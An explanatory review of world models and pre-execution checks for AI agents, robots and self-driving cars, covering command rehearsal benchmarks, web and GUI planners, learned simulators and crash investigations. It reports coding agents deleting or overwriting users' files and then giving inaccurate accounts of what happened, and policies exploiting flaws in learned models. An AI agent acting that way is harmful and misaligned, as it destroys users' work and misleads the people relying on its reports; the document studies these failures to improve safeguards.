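| What the approving model receives | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
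|---|---|---|
| No approval step | 71.6% | – |
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The same language model made the predictions after reading the command and the files it refers to. The predictions prevented as much harm as real observations did, since the difference between 3.9% and 7.8% is only four tasks. But they left the approving model so uncertain that it still blocked most of the harmless commands, so a builder who compared only harm rates would choose the predictions and get an agent that can't do its work.

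In one task, the user asked the agent to deploy a project with a compiled tool. The report showed that the tool also replaced a source file with a comment. Caper blocked the tool, and the agent copied the files to their destination itself. In another task, a command to update a database also deleted three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough to block the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part of the update the user wanted. A legitimate update can also shrink a database, so interpreting this kind of evidence still takes some judgement.

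On SABER, a set of 682 tasks with a wider range of dangers, such as leaked passwords and weakened security settings, Caper reduced harm from 19.7% to 6.7%. Five systems that judge the text of a command reduced it to between 14.8% and 18.8%. But with Caper, the agent also completed fewer tasks without harm (48.6%, down from 57.4%), because it stopped or asked the user more often.

Showing the agent the changes afterwards worked less well. Wu and colleagues tested YoloFS, which lists the changed files after each command and lets the agent undo them. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks and left the damage in place in 33 of the other 36. On SABER, YoloFS ended with slightly more harm than no approval at all, 21.2% against 19.7%. That gap could be chance, but Wu and colleagues give a sound reason for it, which is that nobody can take back a password once a program has sent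 it.

Caper has the same weaknesses as any copy. With the network off, it can report that a program tried to contact a server but not what the server would have done. Neither set of tasks included a program that does no damage during the rehearsal but causes damage later.

### Which actions need a check

Caper's check takes about 4 seconds per command. Suppose a command has a 1% chance of doing damage. If undoing the damage takes a minute, the expected loss is 0.6 seconds and the check isn't worth the wait. If the command destroys eight hours of work, the expected loss is nearly 5 minutes. The check is then worthwhile even if the chance of damage is only 1 in 7,000, provided it catches the damage.

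*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) gives a set of rules that follow this reasoning. The agent may edit files and run tests freely, but it must ask the user before deleting files or database tables, overwriting shared history, removing installed packages, or doing anything other people will see, such as sending a message. It also may not use destructive shortcuts to get around an obstacle.

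A list of commands is only a rough guide to which actions can be undone, because that depends on the circumstances. A deleted file can be restored if version control has a copy, but any uncommitted changes in it are lost. An agent can often choose a reversible alternative, such as moving files to a holding folder instead of deleting them.

Asking a person for approval is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Wu and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users approve 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent, Claude Code. Most of those requests may well deserve approval, but someone who has approved fifty in a row is unlikely to read the next one closely.

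Trial and error can be unsafe even in software. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) points out that an agent experimenting in a live account can move real money or do other things it can't reverse. Yang also proposes that world models predict how much time and computing an action will take. An agent could then try something that takes a minute before it starts a job that runs for hours.

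### The whole page or only the change

Web agents can't copy other people's websites, so they have to rely more on prediction. A *text world model* takes the current situation and a possible action and predicts, in text, the web page, terminal output or tool response that would follow. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has the model predict the next page before it clicks "Purchase", and changes its plan if the predicted page contains an error or an unintended charge. This works only if the model's input or training data contains some sign of the charge.

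The model can predict the whole next page or only what changes. Suppose a shop's page takes up 5,000 tokens, and clicking "Add to basket" changes the number beside the basket from 0 to 1. To predict the whole page, the model has to reproduce thousands of tokens correctly to convey one new digit, but it can describe the change in a sentence, which is enough to compare this click with another. To predict what the next click would do, the planner also needs to know what else is on the page. One system, DynaWeb, solves this by applying the predicted change to the old page.

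In their survey of text world models, Li and colleagues recommend predicting the full next state where it is compact, as in text games, and only the change where pages are long. In some structured text games, trained models predict the full next state with about 99% accuracy. Li and colleagues also report that when WebDreamer's developers compared formats, descriptions of the change worked about as well as full pages for judging the next action but got worse fastest as the planner looked further ahead.

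Looking further ahead is hard in any format because errors build up with each predicted step. A one-step prediction avoids this and can distinguish "Archive" from "Delete", but it can't show that a form will require a missing document three pages later. *MCP-Cosmos* (2026) describes a planner that looks several steps ahead. The agent proposes a tool call, receives a simulated response and revises its plan, repeating this until the plan seems workable. It calls the real tools only after that. Chu and colleagues report that this raised the success rate of tool calls in tests on more than twenty tasks.

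Text world models are also vulnerable to model exploitation. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested language models on Diplomacy, a board game in which all players move at once. The agent proposed several moves, the language model predicted the board after each, and the agent chose the move with the best predicted result. When the language model wasn't given the other players' moves, the predicted gain grew as the agent considered more candidates, but the real gain did not. A web agent is in a similar position when the result of a click depends on what other customers do.

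### From better predictions to finished tasks

WebDreamer, which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2024, was one of the first systems to plan on the web this way. The agent proposes several actions, a language model describes the likely result of each, and the agent carries out the one that scores best, even if all the proposals are bad.

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction*, added a way to reject them all. A judge model gives each predicted result a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. If none is high enough, the agent receives the judge's reasons and proposes new actions. A world model can also suggest what to do before the agent makes its first proposal. All three agents in this comparison used the language model Qwen3-VL-Plus:

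| Agent | VisualWebArena, 233 tasks | Online-Mind2Web, 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 22.7% | 12.7% |
| WebDreamer | 22.7% | 14.7% |
| With action correction | 24.5% | 16.0% |

The agent with action correction solved about four more tasks than WebDreamer on each benchmark, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Prediction seemed to help more with another language model, GLM-4.5V. On 56 tasks from a classified-ads site, the agent without prediction solved 12, WebDreamer solved 19 and the agent with action correction solved 21.

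*Computer-Using World Model* (Guan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a model for Microsoft Word, Excel and PowerPoint, where one wrong click can spoil a long document. The model first describes in words what an action will change, then edits the current screenshot to match. In one example, an agent was asked to protect a workbook with a password. The model generated the screen it predicted would follow each of three different clicks, and the agent correctly chose "Protect Workbook".

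To test the descriptions, they compared the next action that an agent chose from the real screen with the one it chose from the prediction. The two agreed 56% of the time for GPT-4.1-mini and 47% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, up from 50% and 39% before training. The effect on completed tasks was small:

| Agent | No world model | Predicted screenshot | Screenshot and description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 39.0% | 41.9% | 41.4% |
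| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.6% | 44.2% | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 47.2% | 46.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39.2% | 40.7% | 36.5% |

Adding the predicted description to the predicted screenshot made every agent perform worse, and two did worse than with no world model. Guan and colleagues suggest that the two predictions sometimes contradicted each other, or that their errors added up.

In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the largest effort so far, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) trained language models on more than 10 million recorded interactions with terminals, code projects, search engines, phones and other systems. On the team's own benchmark, where another language model compares each prediction with the real response, the larger model scored 58.7 out of 100, compared with 58.3 for GPT-5.4 and 54.7 for the same Qwen model without this training. These scores rate the quality of the predictions and are not percentages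 of correct ones. The larger model's scores ranged from 68.5 for software engineering to 37.8 for web search, where nobody can deduce the results from the query alone.

In a second experiment, the Qwen Team trained a smaller model to predict what follows an action, then gave it ordinary tasks without a separate simulator. When the model's reasoning included a prediction of the system's response, that prediction was right 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9% before the training. Its success rate rose from 33.3% to 39.6% on a benchmark of terminal tasks and from 64.5% to 67.9% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repairs.

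In one terminal task, a mail server kept rejecting messages for a mailing list. Before the training, the model wrongly predicted that new delivery routes would be enough, and it ran out of time trying variations. After the training, it correctly predicted that the server would reject an unknown recipient before it checked the routes. The model added the recipients to the server's list and passed the task. Better prediction helped here, but it may not explain the whole gain, since the training also gives the model practice in reasoning about computer systems.

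### Nine agents with a simulator

An accurate simulator is useless to an agent that doesn't know when to run it. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine vision-language models an exact copy of the environment in four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake, finding a place in a building, moving objects with a robot arm, and pushing boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban. At each step, the agent could try an action in the copy or carry it out for real. The table gives averages over all four:

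| Model | Tasks where it used the copy | Success without the copy | Success with the copy available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

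Only the two GPT-5 models improved, and only slightly. Of the other seven, six did worse and one stayed the same. The copy's predictions were exact, so the errors came from how the agents used them. Some agents planned repeatedly without moving, while others misread the result. Requiring every agent to simulate before acting lowered the average success rate on all four tasks.

The study's best-known figure, that five of the nine models used the simulator less than 1% of the time on average, comes from a different test. In that test, the models answered questions about images, and the simulator was a video generator that could be wrong. GPT-5 never used it. Ignoring the simulator was not obviously a mistake, since it was unreliable and access to it barely changed the models' accuracy.

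The way steps were counted may also explain part of the decline with the exact copy. Simulated and real actions counted towards the same limit, so an agent that simulated a lot had fewer steps left to reach its goal. Qian and colleagues found that agents that ran more simulations succeeded less often, but this may be because agents simulated more on harder tasks.

All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and agents have improved a great deal since. There seems to be no published repeat with newer models. In September 2026, *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) still cited the result as a reason to give agents a different aid, an explicit estimate of the present state. Caper avoids the problem because its software rehearses every command automatically and gives the result to a separate model. For now, that looks safer than letting the agent decide whether to rehearse.

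### A folder that didn't exist

In July 2025 Google's coding agent Gemini CLI destroyed a set of files belonging to Anuraag Gupta, a product manager. Gupta described the loss online, under the username anuraag2601, in *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*. Gupta had asked the agent to rename a folder and move its contents into a new folder inside it. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the agent correctly noted that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in, and proposed creating the new folder first and then moving the files.

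The command to create the folder failed. The agent continued as if it had worked, and its moves overwrote all but one of the files, according to the database's summary, *Incident 1178*. This can happen because some move commands treat a destination that doesn't exist as a new file name. If an agent moves files A, B and C to "new" when there is no folder called "new", the first command renames A to "new". The second replaces that file with B, and the third replaces it with C, so only the contents of C are left.

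If the agent had listed the contents of the parent folder after the first command, it would have found that the new folder wasn't there. Rehearsing the moves in a copy would have shown the files disappearing. The agent later wrote that it had sent the files to an unknown location, using move commands it had "misinterpreted as successful". If the moves overwrote the files, that explanation was also wrong, and searching for the files would have been pointless.

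The general remedy is to check the state the next step depends on, not the message a command returns. An agent can also arrange its steps so that a mistake shows up before anything is lost. To move 200 files, it can copy them, compare the copies with the originals, and only then delete the originals.

If a payment request times out, the agent doesn't know whether the payment went through, and it may pay twice if it tries again. It should look up the order first. Some payment services also accept a unique number with each request so that they can ignore repeats.

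The cause is less clear in the second case. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that another coding agent, Antigravity, erased an entire hard drive. The agent told the user that "a code error" was to blame and recommended recovery software. It wrote this after the event, so the message isn't reliable evidence of what the agent had expected the command to do. Whatever the cause, a preview of the folders to be deleted could have exposed the mistake, and limiting the agent to the project's folder would have protected the rest of the drive. That limit would not have saved Gupta's files, because they were inside the folder the agent was allowed to change.

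*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) lists irreversible actions by agents from several companies, including Replit, Google, Anthropic and Cursor, so the problem isn't confined to one product. But we can't estimate from these cases how often such accidents happen, because nobody counts the sessions that went well, and people are more likely to publish a spectacular loss than a small one. We also can't use them to rank the products, since a popular agent will have more accidents even if it is safer per task. The cases don't prove that a check would have worked either, because an agent that misreads the result of one command can also misread a folder listing. To estimate the benefit of a check, researchers need to run the same tasks with and without it, as in the tests of Caper, and even those figures describe tasks that researchers designed to go wrong.

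## Planning in robots and vehicles

Robots and vehicles can't test actions in an exact copy of their surroundings, as a coding agent can in a copy of a project, so engineers use world models instead. These models serve three purposes, which tolerate different errors. A model used to choose actions while the machine is running must be fast and rank the available plans correctly, but new observations can correct some of its mistakes. A model used to train a policy beforehand can be slower, but training may take millions of steps, which gives the policy many chances to learn to exploit the model's flaws. When a model is used to test finished policies before release, an error that lowers every score equally doesn't affect which policy looks best, but it does affect whether that policy looks safe enough.

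Self-driving companies use generated scenes for testing and training, and training walking robots in physics simulators is an established method. Self-driving vehicles on public roads have long predicted where other road users will go and planned around them. Planners that use camera images and search a large learned model are still limited to laboratories, where a 70% success rate at moving a cup is considered good.

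### Choosing actions on a real arm

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes tests of V-JEPA 2-AC, the embedding model trained on about 62 hours of robot data, in two laboratories that did not appear in that data. A robot arm had to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere. The researchers gave the planner three goal images, which showed the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. The planner worked toward these for 4, 10 and 4 steps, in that order. The arm succeeded in 80% of 20 trials with a cup and 65% of 20 with a box. Octo, a policy trained to imitate demonstrations, succeeded in 15% with the cup and 10% with the box.

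With 20 trials, a measured rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate from 56% to 94%. The planner took 16 seconds to plan each action, so the 18 steps took nearly five minutes. A planner that used NVIDIA's video generator Cosmos needed 4 minutes per action, or more than an hour per attempt, and never completed the task. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well, because the model had to infer the directions of movement from an image that often didn't show the robot's base.

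The intermediate images supplied much of the plan. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, V-JEPA 2-AC received only the final image and failed every trial. Adding a second model, which searches for a coarse path and sets subgoals, raised success to 70% with the cup and 60% with the box. The table also includes the experiment by Crosby and colleagues, whose planner takes over only when the normal policy stops making progress.

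| System | Task | Information about the goal | Trials | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Move a cup | Three images | 20 | 80% |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Move a cup | Final image | 50 | 0% |
| V-JEPA 2-AC, two levels | Move a cup | Final image | 50 | 70% |
| V-JEPA 2-AC, two levels | Move a box | Final image | 50 | 60% |
| Policy alone | Open a lunchbox | Trained for this task | 120 | 40% |
| Policy with corrections | Open a lunchbox | Trained for this task | 50 | 60% |

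A larger model also helps, but apparently less than subgoals do. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors with up to 8 billion weights on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. Given a single image of the final state, the largest model grasped an object in 67% of trials, lifted one in 50% and completed pick-and-place in 27%. The model half its size reached 60%, 30% and 21%. π0.5, a policy given written instructions, did better at pick-and-place (53%) but never completed the lift, possibly because its training data rarely included the word "lift". The set-ups differ too much to compare the 27% directly with the two-level planner's 70%.

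Larger models did better only with suitable training. In a simulated task where a robot arm had to go around an obstacle, Zholus and colleagues found that a model with 300 million weights did better than one with a billion when both were trained on two-step rollouts. With ten-step rollouts, success rose steadily with training computation. Planning with the largest model took several seconds, even on several processors.

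The planner for the lunchbox is much faster because its model has only 30 million weights. It plans a correction in 108 milliseconds, while the policy takes 180 milliseconds to propose actions. The arm had to grip a cloth lid and open the box within 30 seconds, from starting positions up to 9 degrees away from those in the demonstrations. In the hardest trials, which started at least 6.5 degrees away, success rose from 23% to 71%. This design needs a competent policy and recordings of its failures, including the 120 trials of the policy alone, so it can't plan for a new task from one photograph as V-JEPA 2-AC can.

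### Training a policy in the model

*Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) trained a network to predict the movement of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, from its last 32 observations and actions. During training, the network predicted eight steps ahead, using its own predictions as input. The researchers then trained a walking policy on the network's predictions and transferred it to the real robot, where it followed speed commands and stayed upright after unexpected knocks.

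On the real robot, the policy trained with the learned model and one trained directly in a physics simulator both scored 0.90 for following commands. Direct training took 10 minutes, while the learned-model method took 55, including 50 to train the model itself. But the learned-model method used 6 million simulated steps instead of 250 million. At the robot's rate of 50 steps a second, that is 33 hours of walking instead of 58 days.

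The comparison shows that a learned model can be accurate enough for this job, but not that it can do without a simulator, because a simulator generated the 6 million steps. Early in training, the policy also exploited the model's mistakes, so predicted rewards were higher than real ones until new data corrected the model. On hardware, trying out such a policy could break the robot. The researchers acknowledge that the best policies trained in accurate physics simulators still perform better.

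Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, trained a video model on real recordings. For each task, one person spent about six hours operating two robot arms without trying to complete the task perfectly. The trained model ran fast enough for a person to operate the simulated arms live, so a person could record demonstrations of placing a mug on a plate without a real mug, plate or robot arm.

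Four types of policy were trained on either 100 simulated demonstrations or 100 real ones, then tested on real arms. Average scores, which include credit for partly completed tasks, were reported for three of them. Two did about equally well with either source. One averaged 87.9 with simulated demonstrations and 90.3 with real ones, and the other averaged 76.2 with simulated demonstrations and 73.6 with real ones. The third, π0.5, averaged 73.1 with simulated demonstrations, about 16 points below its 88.8 with real ones. Each task score comes from only ten runs on the real arms, so small differences mean little. The model also needed six hours of recordings before it could produce the simulated demonstrations.

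### Ranking policies and predicting failure rates

Testing on hardware is slow. *GigaWorld-1* cites an evaluation of one robot policy in which 2,500 runs took 100 hours of human work. A learned simulator could reduce this work if its results matched the real ones, and most studies measure the match by correlation. A correlation of 1 means that predicted and real success rates lie on a rising straight line, but the two rates can still differ. If three policies really fail 1%, 2% and 4% of the time and the simulator predicts 5%, 10% and 20%, the correlation is perfect even though every predicted failure rate is five times too high.

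In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) compared how eight policies performed on a real two-armed robot and in an adapted version of the Veo video generator. The full study included more than 1,600 real trials. In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates. It also correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object would harm the best policy's performance more than a new background or a soft toy on the table would.

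The Gemini Robotics Team also used the simulator to look for dangerous behaviour. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it closed it on a pair of scissors. The researchers reproduced both mistakes with real props. This is a good use for an imperfect simulator because a confirmed failure is informative even if its frequency is unknown. But the episodes lasted only 8 seconds, people had to judge the videos, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

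Simulators can also overestimate real performance. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the correlation between simulated and real scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.99 across four tasks, but the simulated scores were slightly too high on three of them. Because other simulators score too low, a builder can't correct them all by adding the same few points.

Predicted success rates can correlate strongly with real ones and still rank policies incorrectly. *PrimeSim* (2026) reports a comparison model with a correlation of 0.91 across eight policies. The three best policies succeeded 79%, 82% and 85% of the time, but the model predicted about 67%, 69% and 67%, placing the best policy slightly below the other two. PrimeSim's own model ranked all eight correctly, with an average error of 2.8 percentage points and a maximum of 7. That is accurate enough to choose among these policies, but not to tell a 1% failure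 rate from a 3% one. The "real" results in this test came from a physics simulator, so errors on hardware could be larger.

Tests also differ in whether the policy has to react to the simulator's images. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies with 90 real sessions each. But the model received each session's actions in advance, so this tests whether it can predict their results. In a closed-loop test, a wrong image can also lead the policy to choose a wrong action. *RoboWorld* (2026) ran eight policies in a closed loop, and its ranking closely matched a leaderboard of real trials. The match improved with more trials, and the evaluation took 100 processor-hours.

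Learned simulators are particularly bad at predicting failure because their training data often consists mainly of successes. In *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a real arm carried out 30 action sequences that failed to move a cup. A model trained further on successful demonstrations predicted images closer to success than to failure for 27 of these sequences. The researchers then altered successful demonstrations, for example by making the gripper let go too early, ran them on the arm, and trained on the recorded results. Two models trained this way made the same error on 10 and 12 of the 30 sequences.

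Such a repair can also make a model too pessimistic. On one set of simulated tasks, Xu and colleagues cut the model's share of failures rated as successes from 80% to 30%, but raised its share of successes rated as failures from 31% to 38%. On another set, the original model almost never rated a failure as a success because it rated nearly everything as a failure.

*DreamTrue* (2026) describes baseline models that show a completed task after a missed grasp. Such errors inflate the predicted success rates of weak policies most. The baselines' predictions roughly followed 0.919 × (true rate) + 0.087, so a policy that succeeds 5% of the time would get about 13%, while one that succeeds 95% of the time would get 96%. DreamTrue's own model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points, measured against a physics simulator.

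More realistic video does not necessarily make a world model better at predicting outcomes. *GigaWorld-1* scores a distorted video with the correct outcome higher than a convincing video with the wrong one. *Physical Canvas* (2026) found that training on state information as well as video raised the average correlation with real success from 0.60 to 0.89 across four tasks.

### The companies' own roads

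Driving companies have a stronger reason to simulate, because the most important situations are rare and dangerous. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a simulator, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that generates both camera images and lidar, the distance measurements from the car's laser sensors. One simulation starts from a recorded drive and has the car avoid a vehicle going the wrong way. A version that needs less compute runs longer scenes. According to The Decoder, Waymo reports nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles on real roads and billions in virtual worlds.

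Wayve, a British company, has developed similar models. Its technical report *GAIA-2* (2025) presents a model that generates common and rare driving scenes from several cameras. Wayve uses the model's successor, GAIA-3, which launched in December 2025 with 15 billion weights, to evaluate its driving system. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the company says that early studies closely match real driving results and that GAIA-3 has cut rejections of synthetic tests fivefold. Fewer rejections save money but don't show that the remaining tests predict crashes.

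Waymo and Waabi both sell autonomous driving, so they benefit if regulators and customers trust their simulators. Waymo calls its rare scenarios a more rigorous safety benchmark, but a scenario can be difficult without being accurate. Waabi's more useful criterion is that the system should drive in the simulator as it would on the road in exactly the same situation. Outsiders could check this if companies published matched real and simulated drives, including those in which the system drove differently.

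Even an accurate simulator can't provide an overall crash rate by itself. Suppose a car crashes in 1 of 100 simulated encounters with a wrong-way driver, and such encounters happen once per million miles. They would then add one crash per 100 million miles. If real wrong-way drivers are harder to avoid than simulated ones, and the car would actually crash in 5 of 100 encounters, the figure is one per 20 million. Driving more virtual miles doesn't change either estimate or ensure that the tests cover ordinary situations. In October 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses, and Waymo recalled its software that December.

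### The pedestrian whose past disappeared

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its investigation in 2019 as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at almost 20 metres per second and was about 110 metres away. Its software then kept changing its classification:

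| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane, or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

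Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. A planner needs more than one position to estimate speed. If a person has moved 0.7 metres sideways in half a second, it can estimate a speed of 1.4 metres per second and predict that they will be in the car's lane three seconds later. The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, so it never predicted that Herzberg would cross the road.

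Given these predictions, the planner did not call for braking, because the object appeared to be standing still or moving along another lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around a stationary object. At 1.2 seconds, that plan no longer worked, and a separate rule delayed any emergency response for one second to prevent sudden braking for false alarms. The car hit Herzberg at about 17 metres per second. Braking at 7 metres per second squared throughout the last 1.2 seconds would have reduced this to roughly 8.

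The investigators concluded that the crash happened mainly because the human operator was looking at a phone instead of watching the road. They also criticised Uber's safety procedures. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes. When the company replayed the sensor data, the revised system began to brake more than 4 seconds before the original impact time. A test that gave the planner the object's correct label and speed would have missed the original fault. A simulator can find it only by generating sensor data realistic enough to cause the same classification errors.

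### A frontal collision treated as a side impact

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise vehicle, which braked but hit her too. Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes. Their findings appeared in January 2024.

The Cruise vehicle detected the collision but classified it as a side impact, partly because it had tracked the pedestrian's position inaccurately. The pedestrian was under the vehicle. The software would have kept the vehicle in place after a frontal impact, but its response to a side impact was to pull over out of traffic, which can be sensible after a minor scrape. The vehicle therefore moved forward about 6 metres, reaching 3.4 metres per second and dragging the pedestrian with it.

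A camera on the left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them as part of a person. It stopped the vehicle because of abnormal wheel speeds, and it still had no representation of a person underneath. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking.
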